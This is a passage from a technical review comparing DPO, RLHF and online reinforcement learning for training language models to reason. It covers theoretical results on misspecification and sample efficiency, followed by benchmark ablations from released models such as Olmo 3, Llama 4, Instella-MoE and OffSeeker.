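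DPO outperforms RLHF if the limit applies to the reward model instead. The reward model fits the data best by giving all three answers the same score, so RLHF has no basis for changing the policy. DPO's policy is unrestricted, so it can make A and B about equally likely and nearly eliminate C, which raises the objective to 0.96.

Shi and colleagues also prove that fresh samples may not help when only the policy is misspecified. In one such case, online DPO does no better than offline DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to make its loss approximate the RLHF objective.

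The researchers tested their predictions with GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, on data about safe and unsafe replies. RLHF beat online DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers, but lost to it when they trained only the last part of the reward model. RLHF also gained a clear advantage when they scaled up the rewards. Their theory predicts this because online DPO's loss approximates the RLHF objective less closely when rewards are larger.

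If the goal in mathematics is to match a known answer, the check is the true reward by definition. Only the first two rows of the table then apply, and online DPO can at best tie with perfectly optimised reinforcement learning. The first row would predict the near tie between online DPO and GRPO on mathematics if an 8-billion-parameter model can come close to the best policy. Shi and colleagues cite PPO's win on APPS as support for the second row, but this evidence is weak because the two runs also differed in other ways.

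### Why the mix of pairs matters

In the example where RLHF outperforms DPO, DPO merely fails to improve the policy. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) point out in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that this example depends on a symmetrical reward, and they prove that DPO can also make a policy worse.

In the proofs, DPO is a projection. Each policy has an implicit reward, so the policies a network can represent correspond to a limited set of rewards. DPO picks the reward in this set whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones. Closeness is measured by a sum of KL divergences over pairs of answers, each weighted by how often the pair appears in the data. If the set contains the true reward, the weights don't matter, because one policy fits every pair. Otherwise, no policy in the network's range fits every pair, and frequent pairs have more influence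 on which one DPO picks.

In their example, answers A, B and C have rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, so it can make A more likely only by making B less likely. The table shows the results for β = 2, with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

| | A (reward 2) | B (reward 3) | C (reward 1) | Average reward |
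|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs compare A with C | 51% | 19% | 31% | 1.88 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs compare A with B | 25% | 42% | 33% | 2.09 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 23% | 45% | 32% | 2.13 |

When most pairs compare A with C, DPO correctly learns that A is better than C. But raising the probability of A lowers the probability of B, the best answer, and the few pairs that include B carry too little weight to prevent this. B becomes the least likely answer, and average reward falls below its starting level.

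Each answer in this example starts with probability 1/3, so global coverage holds with C_glo = 3. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage is not enough for DPO to succeed. This is consistent with Song and colleagues' guarantee, because that guarantee also requires an accurate implicit reward, which the policy in this example cannot express.

A reasoning dataset could have the same kind of imbalance. Obviously wrong solutions are usually plentiful, so most pairs might compare one of them with a sound solution, and few might compare two plausible methods. A policy that cannot fit all the pairs would then mainly fit those with an obviously wrong solution. Nobody has shown that this happens with real solutions, and a network with billions of weights has far more freedom to fit the pairs than one with a single adjustable number.

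Their correction, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number δ to the implicit reward of each stored answer. These numbers absorb the part of the true reward that the policy cannot express. Left unrestricted, they could fit the preferences by themselves and the policy would learn nothing, so a penalty pushes them towards values that satisfy

average of δ · ∇log π_ref(y | x) = 0

If corrections that meet this condition were added to the reward, RLHF would still first move the policy in the same direction. In the example, the condition requires equal corrections for A and B. Corrections of 1.5 for both and 0 for C leave implicit rewards of −0.5 for A, +0.5 for B and 0 for C, which the policy can represent. The policy then gives B a probability of 42%, close to RLHF's 45%. The proof that AuxDPO matches RLHF applies when β is large, which keeps the policy near its starting point.

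Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO with Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro. Training on general preference data raised accuracy on the mathematics questions from 11.8% to 16.5% with DPO and 22.3% with AuxDPO. After training on other MMLU-Pro questions, accuracy was 29.0% with DPO and 30.8% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO did better in both cases, but the main experiments did not include RLHF, so they don't show how much of a gap with RLHF remained.

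### Learning a simple reward from fewer samples

DPO may also need more data than RLHF when both models are adequate. Shi and colleagues note that a reward model only has to score the finished answer. A policy has to choose each token according to how well the rest of the answer is likely to go. That depends on the reference model's behaviour as well as the reward, so a simple reward can require a complicated policy.

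They prove this for a task with two tokens. The first token has d features, of which only k affect its reward. A reward model can look for a solution that uses few features. The DPO policy's score for the first token must also include the expected value of what follows, which can involve all d features. With n preference pairs, the squared errors are roughly

reward model: k log d / n

DPO: at least d / n

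If 10 of 1,000 features matter, these come to 69/n and 1,000/n, so the reward model needs about 14 times less data, ignoring constant factors.

The reward model's advantage is likely to be smaller in practice. Achieving the lower error requires searching over small sets of features, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. A faster method has a guaranteed error of about √(k log d / n). The lower limit on DPO's error is proved only for datasets of roughly d² pairs or more, and at that size the faster method's guarantee is weaker than DPO's. With a million pairs in the example, the guaranteed error is about 0.008 for the faster method and 0.001 for DPO.

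Real rewards may not be very sparse either. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which 4.2–7.5% of a reward model's features were enough. With 4,096 features, the formula puts the reward model's error at 35–62% of DPO's, so DPO would need 1.6–2.9 times as much data to match it.

Their experiments agree with the theorem. With 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, a reward model built from GPT-2 Large predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did as data became scarcer. They also cite larger experiments by other researchers, some on mathematics, in which DPO learned the reward less well than an ordinary reward model did.

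### When checking is easier than producing

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out that a reward model learns from stored preferences, so using it to label new answers adds no information about people's preferences beyond what the data already contain. They prove that RLHF and DPO give the same policy, even with limited data, if the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards and optimisation is perfect.

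Their experiments contradicted this prediction. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, with the policy and the reward model starting from the same model and using the same preference data. For online DPO, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest became the next pair. Online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's across a range of dataset sizes, although both used the same loss and training settings.

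Their explanation is that judging whether an answer is good can be simpler than producing a good one. Judging a route through a maze only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires choosing the right direction at every junction. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions, even when they can express complicated ones. RLHF first finds a simple reward that fits the data, and then only has to consider policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO searches among all policies.

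They prove that RLHF then picks the policy that fits the preference data best within this smaller set. Each simple reward has one best policy, and that policy's implicit reward predicts the same preferences as the simple reward. The best-fitting reward therefore corresponds to the best-fitting policy. The proof requires that the network can represent this policy exactly.

Several results support the explanation. Reward models predicted held-out preferences better than implicit rewards did. Reward models much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as larger ones, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. Nearly tripling the number of training prompts hardly helped online DPO, so its advantage did not come just from more samples.

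Swamy and colleagues also predicted that the advantage would disappear when checking a summary was as hard as producing one, and tested this in two ways. When they asked for two-word summaries, online DPO improved on offline DPO by about one point at most. When they scored summaries by their word overlap with a human-written summary, online DPO brought no improvement. Calculating that score requires the human summary, and anyone who had it could copy it.

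Better coverage could also explain the smaller gap in the test with two-word summaries. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than long ones, so stored pairs cover more of what the policy might write. The word-overlap test avoids this problem because its summaries were of normal length. But a reward model has no access to the human summary of a new post, so online DPO may have failed in that test simply because its labels were poor.

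### Whether mathematics and code fit the argument

Mathematics and code fit the argument very well in one sense, because running test cases is much simpler than writing a program, and comparing a final answer with a known one is simpler than solving the problem. However, these checks don't have to be learned from preference data, so RLHF gains nothing from their being easy to learn.

The puzzle also disappears when a program marks new solutions, because the results are information that the stored pairs did not contain. Reinforcement learning and online DPO gain this information, but offline DPO does not. This is a simpler explanation of why fresh samples help on mathematics, and it doesn't require a difference between the DPO and GRPO losses.

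The argument applies more directly when a reward model has to judge the work because there is no answer key or set of tests. Following a written proof is usually easier than finding one, but judging a bare final answer may require solving the problem. Mathematics may also be harder to judge with a reward model than summaries are, since a larger reward model raised accuracy on GSM8K in Ivison and colleagues' experiments, whereas Swamy and colleagues saw no clear benefit from one for summaries.

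### Where the theorems conflict and how they relate to long reasoning

The theorems show that DPO and RLHF perform equally well when the networks are adequate, the data are unlimited and cover every answer, and optimisation is perfect. The researchers who proved them disagree about which condition matters most in practice. Song and colleagues emphasise coverage. Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage contributes, but argue that it can't be the whole explanation, because online DPO outperformed offline DPO in their experiments even though both used the same kind of KL regularisation. HyPO's failure to match PPO supports their argument.

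The accounts of online DPO also differ, mainly because they are based on different labels. Shi and colleagues assume that the labels on new answers follow people's true preferences, so online DPO can gain information that RLHF's fixed reward model lacks. Swamy and colleagues, in their experiments, take the labels from a reward model trained on the old data. Training on mathematics with a program that checks answers is closer to Shi and colleagues' case.

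None of these settings closely resembles a long reasoning trace. The examples have three possible answers, the result about sparse rewards covers two tokens, and most of the experiments use summaries or chat. Most of the theorems also assume Bradley-Terry preferences with finite rewards, and labels from a checking program do not fit that assumption.

In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) study answers with many steps and a single label at the end. They prove that if an answer counts as correct only when all H steps succeed, any offline method may need a number of labelled answers that grows as 2^H. The problem resembles a combination lock with two choices at each step. The data may contain many examples of each choice, but almost every full sequence fails, and a failure does not show which step was wrong. Under their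 bound, getting reasonably close to the optimum requires at least 2^(H−2) labelled answers, which is about 260,000 for 20 steps and 275 billion for 40.

This limit applies to all offline methods, not just DPO. It does not show that online training would be better, because trying combinations one at a time would also take an enormous number of attempts. A good starting model does help. A model that guesses between two choices at each of 20 steps succeeds about once in a million attempts, whereas one with 98% accuracy per step, as in the earlier example, usually succeeds.

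Labels for individual steps would also help, but much less when an answer's score is the sum of its steps' scores, so that one mistake does not ruin the whole answer. Ren and Xie show that, in that case, the number of answers needed grows roughly as H⁴ with a single final label, and step labels can reduce it by at most a factor of about H.

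## Released models that train reasoning with DPO

Some developers publish a model's test scores after each stage of its training. These scores come from much larger training runs than most of the experiments described so far, but the runs weren't controlled trials, so an improvement after a DPO stage doesn't show what reinforcement learning would have achieved in its place. A few developers also ran ablations, repeating the training with one stage changed or left out.

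### DPO before and after reinforcement learning

In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Nathan Lambert and Finbarr Timbers, who both worked on the Olmo 3 models, trace how training recipes changed. Meta trained Llama 3 (July 2024) in six rounds without online reinforcement learning. In each round, a model wrote several answers to every prompt, a reward model selected the best, and Meta then applied SFT followed by DPO. The best models from one round seeded the next.

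Tülu 3 (November 2024), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), kept DPO after SFT and added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as a third stage. Ai2 had found that DPO performed about as well as PPO on preference data and used much less compute.

DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) had no DPO stage. DeepSeek first applied GRPO to a pretrained model without any SFT, then used the result to seed reasoning behaviour in the main run, which alternated SFT with large-scale reinforcement learning. According to Timbers, DPO then began to disappear from the leading training recipes.

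Meta kept DPO for Llama 4 but moved it to the end of post-training. In its April 2025 announcement of the models, *The Llama 4 herd*, Meta wrote that SFT and DPO can "over-constrain the model", which limits exploration during later reinforcement learning and lowers accuracy, particularly in reasoning, coding and mathematics. The concern is plausible because reinforcement learning can only reward solutions that the model tries. If earlier training makes the model's answers too uniform, its attempts at a problem will more often be all right or all wrong, and GRPO gets no training signal in either case.

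For Llama 4 Maverick, Meta therefore discarded more than half of its SFT data as too easy and ran a light round of SFT on the rest. It then used online reinforcement learning on harder prompts, followed by a light round of DPO to fix remaining problems with response quality. For the much larger Behemoth model, Meta discarded 95% of the SFT data. The announcement gives no ablation figures, and Meta changed the data, the prompts and the order of stages together, so its statement about DPO is a developer's judgement and not a measured result.

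### Delta learning

Olmo 3, which Ai2 released in late 2025, is the strongest counterexample to Meta's view. Its DPO stage uses a method called delta learning. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and proposed that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers, even when neither is better than what the model already writes.

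In a toy experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the number to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1, because the model learned to write more headings and went far beyond the number in the examples. DPO on pairs with equal numbers of headings barely changed the number it wrote.

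Geng and colleagues then replaced Tülu 3's preference data. The original pairs used answers from large models, and GPT-4o scored them for about $10,000. The replacement pairs needed no scoring. A small model wrote every chosen answer, and an even smaller model from the same family wrote every rejected one. The table shows the results of DPO on the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model.

| Preference pairs | GSM8K score of the model that wrote the chosen answers | GSM8K after DPO | MATH after DPO | Average of 11 benchmarks |
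|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 76.0 | 31.2 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 66.2 | 79.8 | 39.9 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 75.7 | 81.5 | 40.9 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 77.7 | 83.4 | 42.6 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 84.2 | 42.6 | 63.0 |

In the first Qwen row, the model that wrote the chosen answers scored almost 10 points lower on GSM8K than the model being trained, which still gained 3.8 points. The gains on MATH are weaker evidence for the hypothesis because all three small models that wrote chosen answers were already better at MATH than the Tülu model, so some of the improvement may be ordinary learning from a stronger source.

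Geng and colleagues also prove a simple version of the claim for linear classifiers. Each classifier is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends on the angle between its direction and the correct one. Let α be the cosine of that angle, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. Training on pairs moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. The useful part of this movement is

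(α_chosen − α_rejected) · (1 − α_student²)

Suppose the student has α = 0.8, so it classifies about 80% of cases correctly. The teachers have α = 0.5 and α = 0.3, or about 67% and 60% correct. The useful part is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, which is positive although both teachers are worse than the student. For a student that is right 90% of the time, the useful part falls to about 0.02.

The teachers' mistakes also push the student in wrong directions. When there are many dimensions, those directions rarely line up with the student's own errors, so the student improves if training stops early enough. The proof is for a linear classifier, which is far simpler than a language model, and it uses a simpler loss than DPO's.

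Geng and colleagues compared 21 datasets built from pairs of Qwen models, with GPT-4o rating the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved until the average difference in rating between chosen and rejected answers reached about 0.55, then levelled off. Two datasets made the model worse, and in both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answers and a model with 32 or 14 billion parameters wrote the rejected ones. Both kinds of answer lost probability during training, which is likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was teaching the model to avoid good answers, because even the rejected ones were much better than its own.

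### Olmo 3 stage by stage

Olmo 3 Think is a reasoning model that writes a long train of thought before it answers. Ai2 first trained it with SFT on about 2.3 million examples, many of them written by the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

For DPO, the developers took prompts from a pool of 200,000. Qwen3 32B generated the chosen answers, and Qwen3 0.6B, about a fiftieth of its size, generated the rejected ones. Nobody checked which answer in a pair was correct. Only about 10% of the prompts were mathematics and 12% were coding, so the pairs mainly contrasted strong with weak reasoning on a wide range of requests.

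The last training stage was reinforcement learning, using a version of GRPO on about 105,000 prompts. Programs checked the answers in mathematics, coding and instruction following, and a language model judged general chat. The table shows scores for the 32-billion-parameter model. AIME is a hard American school mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, OMEGA is a collection of mathematics problems, and ZebraLogic is a collection of logic puzzles.

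| Stage | MATH | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OMEGA | ZebraLogic | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 95.6 | 73.5 | 66.2 | 43.1 | 70.5 | 75.8 |
| DPO | 95.9 | 76.0 | 70.7 | 45.2 | 74.5 | 81.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, 750 steps | 96.1 | 76.8 | 72.5 | 50.6 | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2,300 steps | 96.2 | 80.6 | 78.1 | 53.4 | 80.1 | 83.3 |

DPO improved every score in the table. On LiveCodeBench, it accounted for 6.1 of the 7.5 points gained after SFT. On AIME 2025, it added 4.5 points, compared with 1.8 from the first 750 steps of reinforcement learning and 5.6 from later steps. Reinforcement learning contributed most on OMEGA, but its training data included 15,000 problems from the same source.

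Reinforcement learning was still raising scores when the developers ran out of computing power for it at 2,300 steps. With DPO, they found they had to stop early to get good results, and they tuned the amount of preference data.

Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, a related model that answers without a long chain of thought, started with much lower scores. DPO raised its AIME 2025 score from 8.2 to 23.3, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 57.9. On LiveCodeBench, however, DPO again contributed more, raising the score from 35.4 to 49.6 before reinforcement learning added 5.1 points.

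### Two sets of scores for the 7B model

DPO did not help the 7-billion-parameter Think model on every test. Its MATH score fell from 94.4 to 92.4 after DPO and then rose to 95.1 after reinforcement learning. The standard deviation across repeated MATH tests of one model is typically about 0.25 points, so the fall is too large to be random variation in testing.

The result may still depend on how the test was run. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, tested the same three released versions and found that the MATH score rose after DPO.

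| Olmo 3 7B Think | MATH, Ai2 | MATH, Liu and colleagues | AIME 2025, Ai2 | AIME 2025, Liu and colleagues | LiveCodeBench, Ai2 | LiveCodeBench, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 94.4 | 94.7 | 57.6 | 64.3 | 67.8 | 43.0 |
| DPO | 92.4 | 95.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 75.1 | 45.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 95.1 | 95.2 | 64.6 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 51.9 |

The two sets of tests also differ on how much each method helped. In Ai2's tests, DPO added 7.3 points on LiveCodeBench and reinforcement learning added 0.1. In Liu and colleagues' tests, DPO added 2.9 points and reinforcement learning added 6.0. The two teams probably used different problems or settings for LiveCodeBench, since their scores for the same model differ by more than 20 points. Both found that DPO improved scores on AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, but its share of the total improvement is much less certain than either set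 of scores alone suggests.

### Imitating the chosen answers instead

Olmo 3 tests whether the chosen answers alone could explain DPO's gains. It compares continued SFT on the chosen answers with DPO on the pairs, both starting from a development version of the 7B SFT model. The average in the table covers ten benchmarks.

| Model | Average | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
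| Qwen3 32B (wrote the chosen answers) | 83.2 | 80.3 | 71.0 | 89.6 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (wrote the rejected answers) | 35.1 | 11.2 | 15.2 | 34.4 |
| 7B SFT model | 70.3 | 71.0 | 58.8 | 67.0 |
| After SFT on the chosen answers | 64.5 | 61.0 | 52.8 | 55.1 |
| After DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 75.7 | 66.3 | 72.6 |

Training the model to imitate the chosen answers lowered its score on all ten benchmarks. DPO raised the average by 2.6 points and AIME 2025 by 7.5, although it slightly lowered some scores for general knowledge and reasoning and lowered instruction following by 4.5. The chosen answers therefore helped only when the training contrasted them with the rejected ones.

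It is less clear why imitation did harm, because the chosen answers came from a much stronger model than the one being trained. The developers suggest that these answers were weaker than the SFT data the model had already seen. The change in subject matter could also have contributed, since mathematics made up a far larger share of the SFT data than of the DPO prompts.

These results seem to conflict with the evidence that DPO works best on answers from the model itself, since other models wrote both answers in every pair. The SFT stage had already taught Olmo to reason in the style of similar models, including one from the Qwen family, which may have helped by making the chosen answers fairly likely under the policy. The large difference in quality between the two answers may also have limited likelihood displacement, which is worst when a model represents both answers similarly. The developers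 did not test either explanation.

### Starting reinforcement learning from SFT or DPO

A second ablation is directly relevant to Meta's claim. The developers ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the 7B model, starting from either the SFT version or the DPO version.

| Training | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | ZebraLogic | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 69.6 | 57.6 | 57.9 | 67.8 |
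| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 74.6 | 62.7 | 60.6 | 75.1 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 70.0 | 62.4 | 63.1 | 70.7 |
| SFT, DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 73.2 | 64.2 | 62.9 | 73.4 |

Using all three stages gave the best average. The model that skipped DPO trailed by 2.6 points before reinforcement learning and by 2.2 points after it. If DPO had seriously restricted exploration, that model should have caught up.

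DPO made the model's choice of tokens less varied, as one would expect from Meta's argument. But it also raised pass@k on both AIME sets for every k the developers tested, up to 32. The DPO model could therefore solve more problems within 32 attempts, which gave reinforcement learning more correct solutions to reinforce.

This does not refute Meta's claim for Llama 4, whose data, size and style of reasoning were different. The Olmo ablation also used a single test run for each model. The SFT version already came close on AIME 2025, and 1,000 steps may be too few for it to catch up.

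DPO alone averaged 72.7, against 71.9 for reinforcement learning alone, but this does not show that DPO is the better algorithm. The DPO run learned from a 32B model's answers, while the reinforcement learning run had only the 7B model's own attempts and their scores. A fairer comparison would also give the reinforcement learning run some help from the larger model.

However, DPO had a clear practical advantage because it trains on stored answers and doesn't have to generate new ones during training. Reinforcement learning for the released 7B model took about 15 days, which later software improvements cut to six. Generating the answers used about 14 times as much computing power as training on them.

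### When the same kind of data made a model worse

Liu and colleagues trained Instella-MoE, released in September 2026, with DPO on Olmo 3's preference data. At first, this made the model less accurate than its SFT version. The same recipe did not cause this problem in a conventional model, so they looked for a cause in Instella's architecture.

Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 64 small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to six of them. The model has 16 billion parameters but uses only 2.8 billion for each token. Training normally includes load balancing, which keeps the router from overusing a few experts by making busy experts less likely to be chosen and idle ones more likely.

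DPO used a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸, less than a thousandth of the SFT rate, so it changed the network's weights very slowly. Load balancing was still set up for the faster earlier stages and could shift each expert's routing score by 0.001 per update, regardless of the learning rate.

With load balancing on, the router's first choice of expert differed from the SFT model's for 54% of tokens. With it off, the figure was 5%. Switching it off also made DPO work:

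| Stage | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | MATH | Instruction following (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 77.5 | 71.4 | 48.7 | 94.7 | 81.5 |
| DPO, load balancing off | 77.4 | 73.2 | 53.4 | 94.9 | 77.1 |
| Final model | 76.9 | 73.4 | 54.3 | 94.8 | 83.7 |

Liu and colleagues do not report how far the first attempt fell below SFT. If they had stopped there, the result would have looked like another failure of DPO on reasoning, even though the cause lay outside both the DPO loss and the preference data.

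DPO was also the last stage in which they tried to improve mathematics and coding. They limited reinforcement learning to instruction following because the DPO model was already strong at reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised the instruction-following score from 77.1 to 84.1 but lowered the AIME 2025 score from 73.2 to 65.2. A later stage combined the improved instruction following with the DPO model's reasoning. The drop in the AIME score shows that reinforcement learning can also damage reasoning when it rewards only another skill.

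### DPO for research agents

Research agents are a harder test because they must search the web, read pages and combine what they find over many steps. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (January 2026) built such an agent from Qwen3-8B without online reinforcement learning. They first trained it with SFT on 33,000 successful research sessions. The SFT model then attempted each task several times, and a language model scored the attempts. Pairing the two best attempts with the two worst gave about 21,000 preference pairs for DPO.

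The table compares the results with those of agents that other developers trained with reinforcement learning. GAIA tests general assistants, BrowseComp and its Chinese version BrowseComp-ZH test how well agents search for obscure facts, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) contains difficult academic questions.

| Agent | GAIA | BrowseComp-ZH | BrowseComp | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker 8B, SFT | 47.6 | 24.2 | 10.6 | 11.7 |
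| OffSeeker 8B, DPO | 51.5 | 26.6 | 12.8 | 13.8 |
| WebExplorer 8B, reinforcement learning | 47.6 | 31.8 | 14.6 | 12.4 |
| WebSailor 32B, reinforcement learning | 53.2 | 25.5 | 10.5 | – |
| WebSailor-v2 30B, SFT | 66.0 | 28.3 | 24.4 | 23.9 |
| WebSailor-v2 30B, reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 44.1 | 35.3 | 30.6 |

DPO improved OffSeeker on all six benchmarks in the study, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. The final agent beat WebExplorer, which is the same size, on three benchmarks and lost to it on the other three. It came close to WebSailor, a model four times as large.

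These comparisons don't isolate the training method, because each agent used different data and some started from different models. Each agent's improvement over its own SFT version is a better guide. WebSailor-v2 gained 15.8 points on BrowseComp-ZH from reinforcement learning, compared with OffSeeker's 2.4 from DPO. DeepDive, another agent in the study, lost 0.6 points on the same test after reinforcement learning. The results support the claim that offline training can produce a good small agent, but they don't show that it can improve a given model as much as reinforcement learning can.

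Cost is a stronger argument for DPO here, because every web search an agent makes during online training costs money. Zhou and colleagues tried GRPO on an 8B model and spent about $350 on searches in 50 steps, which took 20 to 30 minutes each. They estimate that searches for WebExplorer's main training run cost more than $2,900. DPO training needed no searches, although the agent had already made many while producing the stored attempts.

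### Offline reinforcement learning without DPO

*PCL-Reasoner-V1.5*, also from January 2026, shows that a developer can train on stored answers without the DPO loss. Lu, Fan and colleagues (2026) started from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had already learned long reasoning through SFT on DeepSeek-R1's answers. The SFT model wrote eight answers to each of about 6,000 difficult mathematics problems, and another language model compared them with the known results. The researchers discarded problems on which all eight answers were right or all were wrong, as in GRPO.

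They then trained on about 30,000 individual answers, with R = 1 for a correct answer and R = −1 for a wrong one, to minimise

L = −Σ R · p(y | x)

Here p is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the policy gives to the answer's tokens. The loss needs no pairs, reference model or critic. Because p lies between 0 and 1, making a wrong answer less likely can reduce the loss only by a limited amount. The push against a wrong answer also weakens in proportion to p, so it largely disappears once the answer's tokens are unlikely.

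Accuracy rose from 85.7% to 90.9% on AIME 2024 and from 84.2% to 85.6% on AIME 2025. The second gain equals less than half a problem on a 30-problem test, although the researchers averaged scores over 32 attempts. The model's answers became 36% longer on AIME 2024 and 53% longer on AIME 2025, so it used more computation.

Lu and colleagues argue that offline training is more stable and efficient than GRPO, but they report no GRPO or DPO run from the same starting model. They acknowledge that a fixed set of answers limits what the model can discover, so the method best suits models that are already strong. Their result adds to the evidence that stored samples can improve such a model when wrong answers are handled carefully in the loss.

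### What developers use DPO for now

DPO is missing from most of the prominent 2026 recipes that Interconnects summarises. Instella-MoE, in the last row, is an exception among newer models.

| Model | Released or described | Main stages after pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo Flash V2 (Xiaomi) | January 2026 | SFT, specialist teachers, distillation into one model |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | January 2026 | SFT, reinforcement learning on text and images |
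| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | February 2026 | SFT, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, agents and general skills |
| DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | More than ten specialists, distillation into one model |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | June 2026 | SFT, two rounds of distillation from more than ten teachers |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft) | June 2026 | Three specialist reinforcement learning runs, SFT on their answers, more reinforcement learning |
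| Instella-MoE | September 2026 | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning for instruction following, distillation |

These summaries are short, so they could omit a small DPO stage, particularly in the specialists' training. They also cover only developers that publish their methods, and the makers of the leading closed models disclose much less.

Four of the recipes use multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which developers train separate specialists and then combine their skills in one model. That model writes its own answers, and the relevant specialist scores every token with

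A = log π_teacher − log π_student

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the advantage is −1.6, and training makes the token less likely. The method provides fresh samples and feedback on individual tokens, both of which offline DPO lacks. It requires a good specialist, which developers usually train with reinforcement learning.

Lambert hypothesises that DPO has declined because it helps most when a model has learned mainly from other models' answers, as Olmo 3 did. Under this hypothesis, such SFT data differ from what the model would naturally write, and DPO can smooth out the resulting flaws. Developers that create SFT data with their own models, refined through reinforcement learning, should have fewer of these flaws to fix. Timbers suspects that fashion has also played a part, because developers have not tested the removal of preference training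 with thorough ablations.

Lambert still considers DPO an efficient choice for a team building its first recipe, but believes that recipes centred on reinforcement learning can keep improving for longer. The 32B Olmo model's AIME 2025 score was still rising after 2,300 steps, which is consistent with this view. But Lambert is not sure that a recipe centred on reinforcement learning is worth using for models of 7 to 30 billion parameters.

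Lambert also expects DPO to work with automatically checked answers, but says researchers find the idea "intellectually less appealing". Lanchantin and colleagues already used such answers in their online DPO, which tied with GRPO on mathematics. However, none of the recipes in the table includes online DPO.
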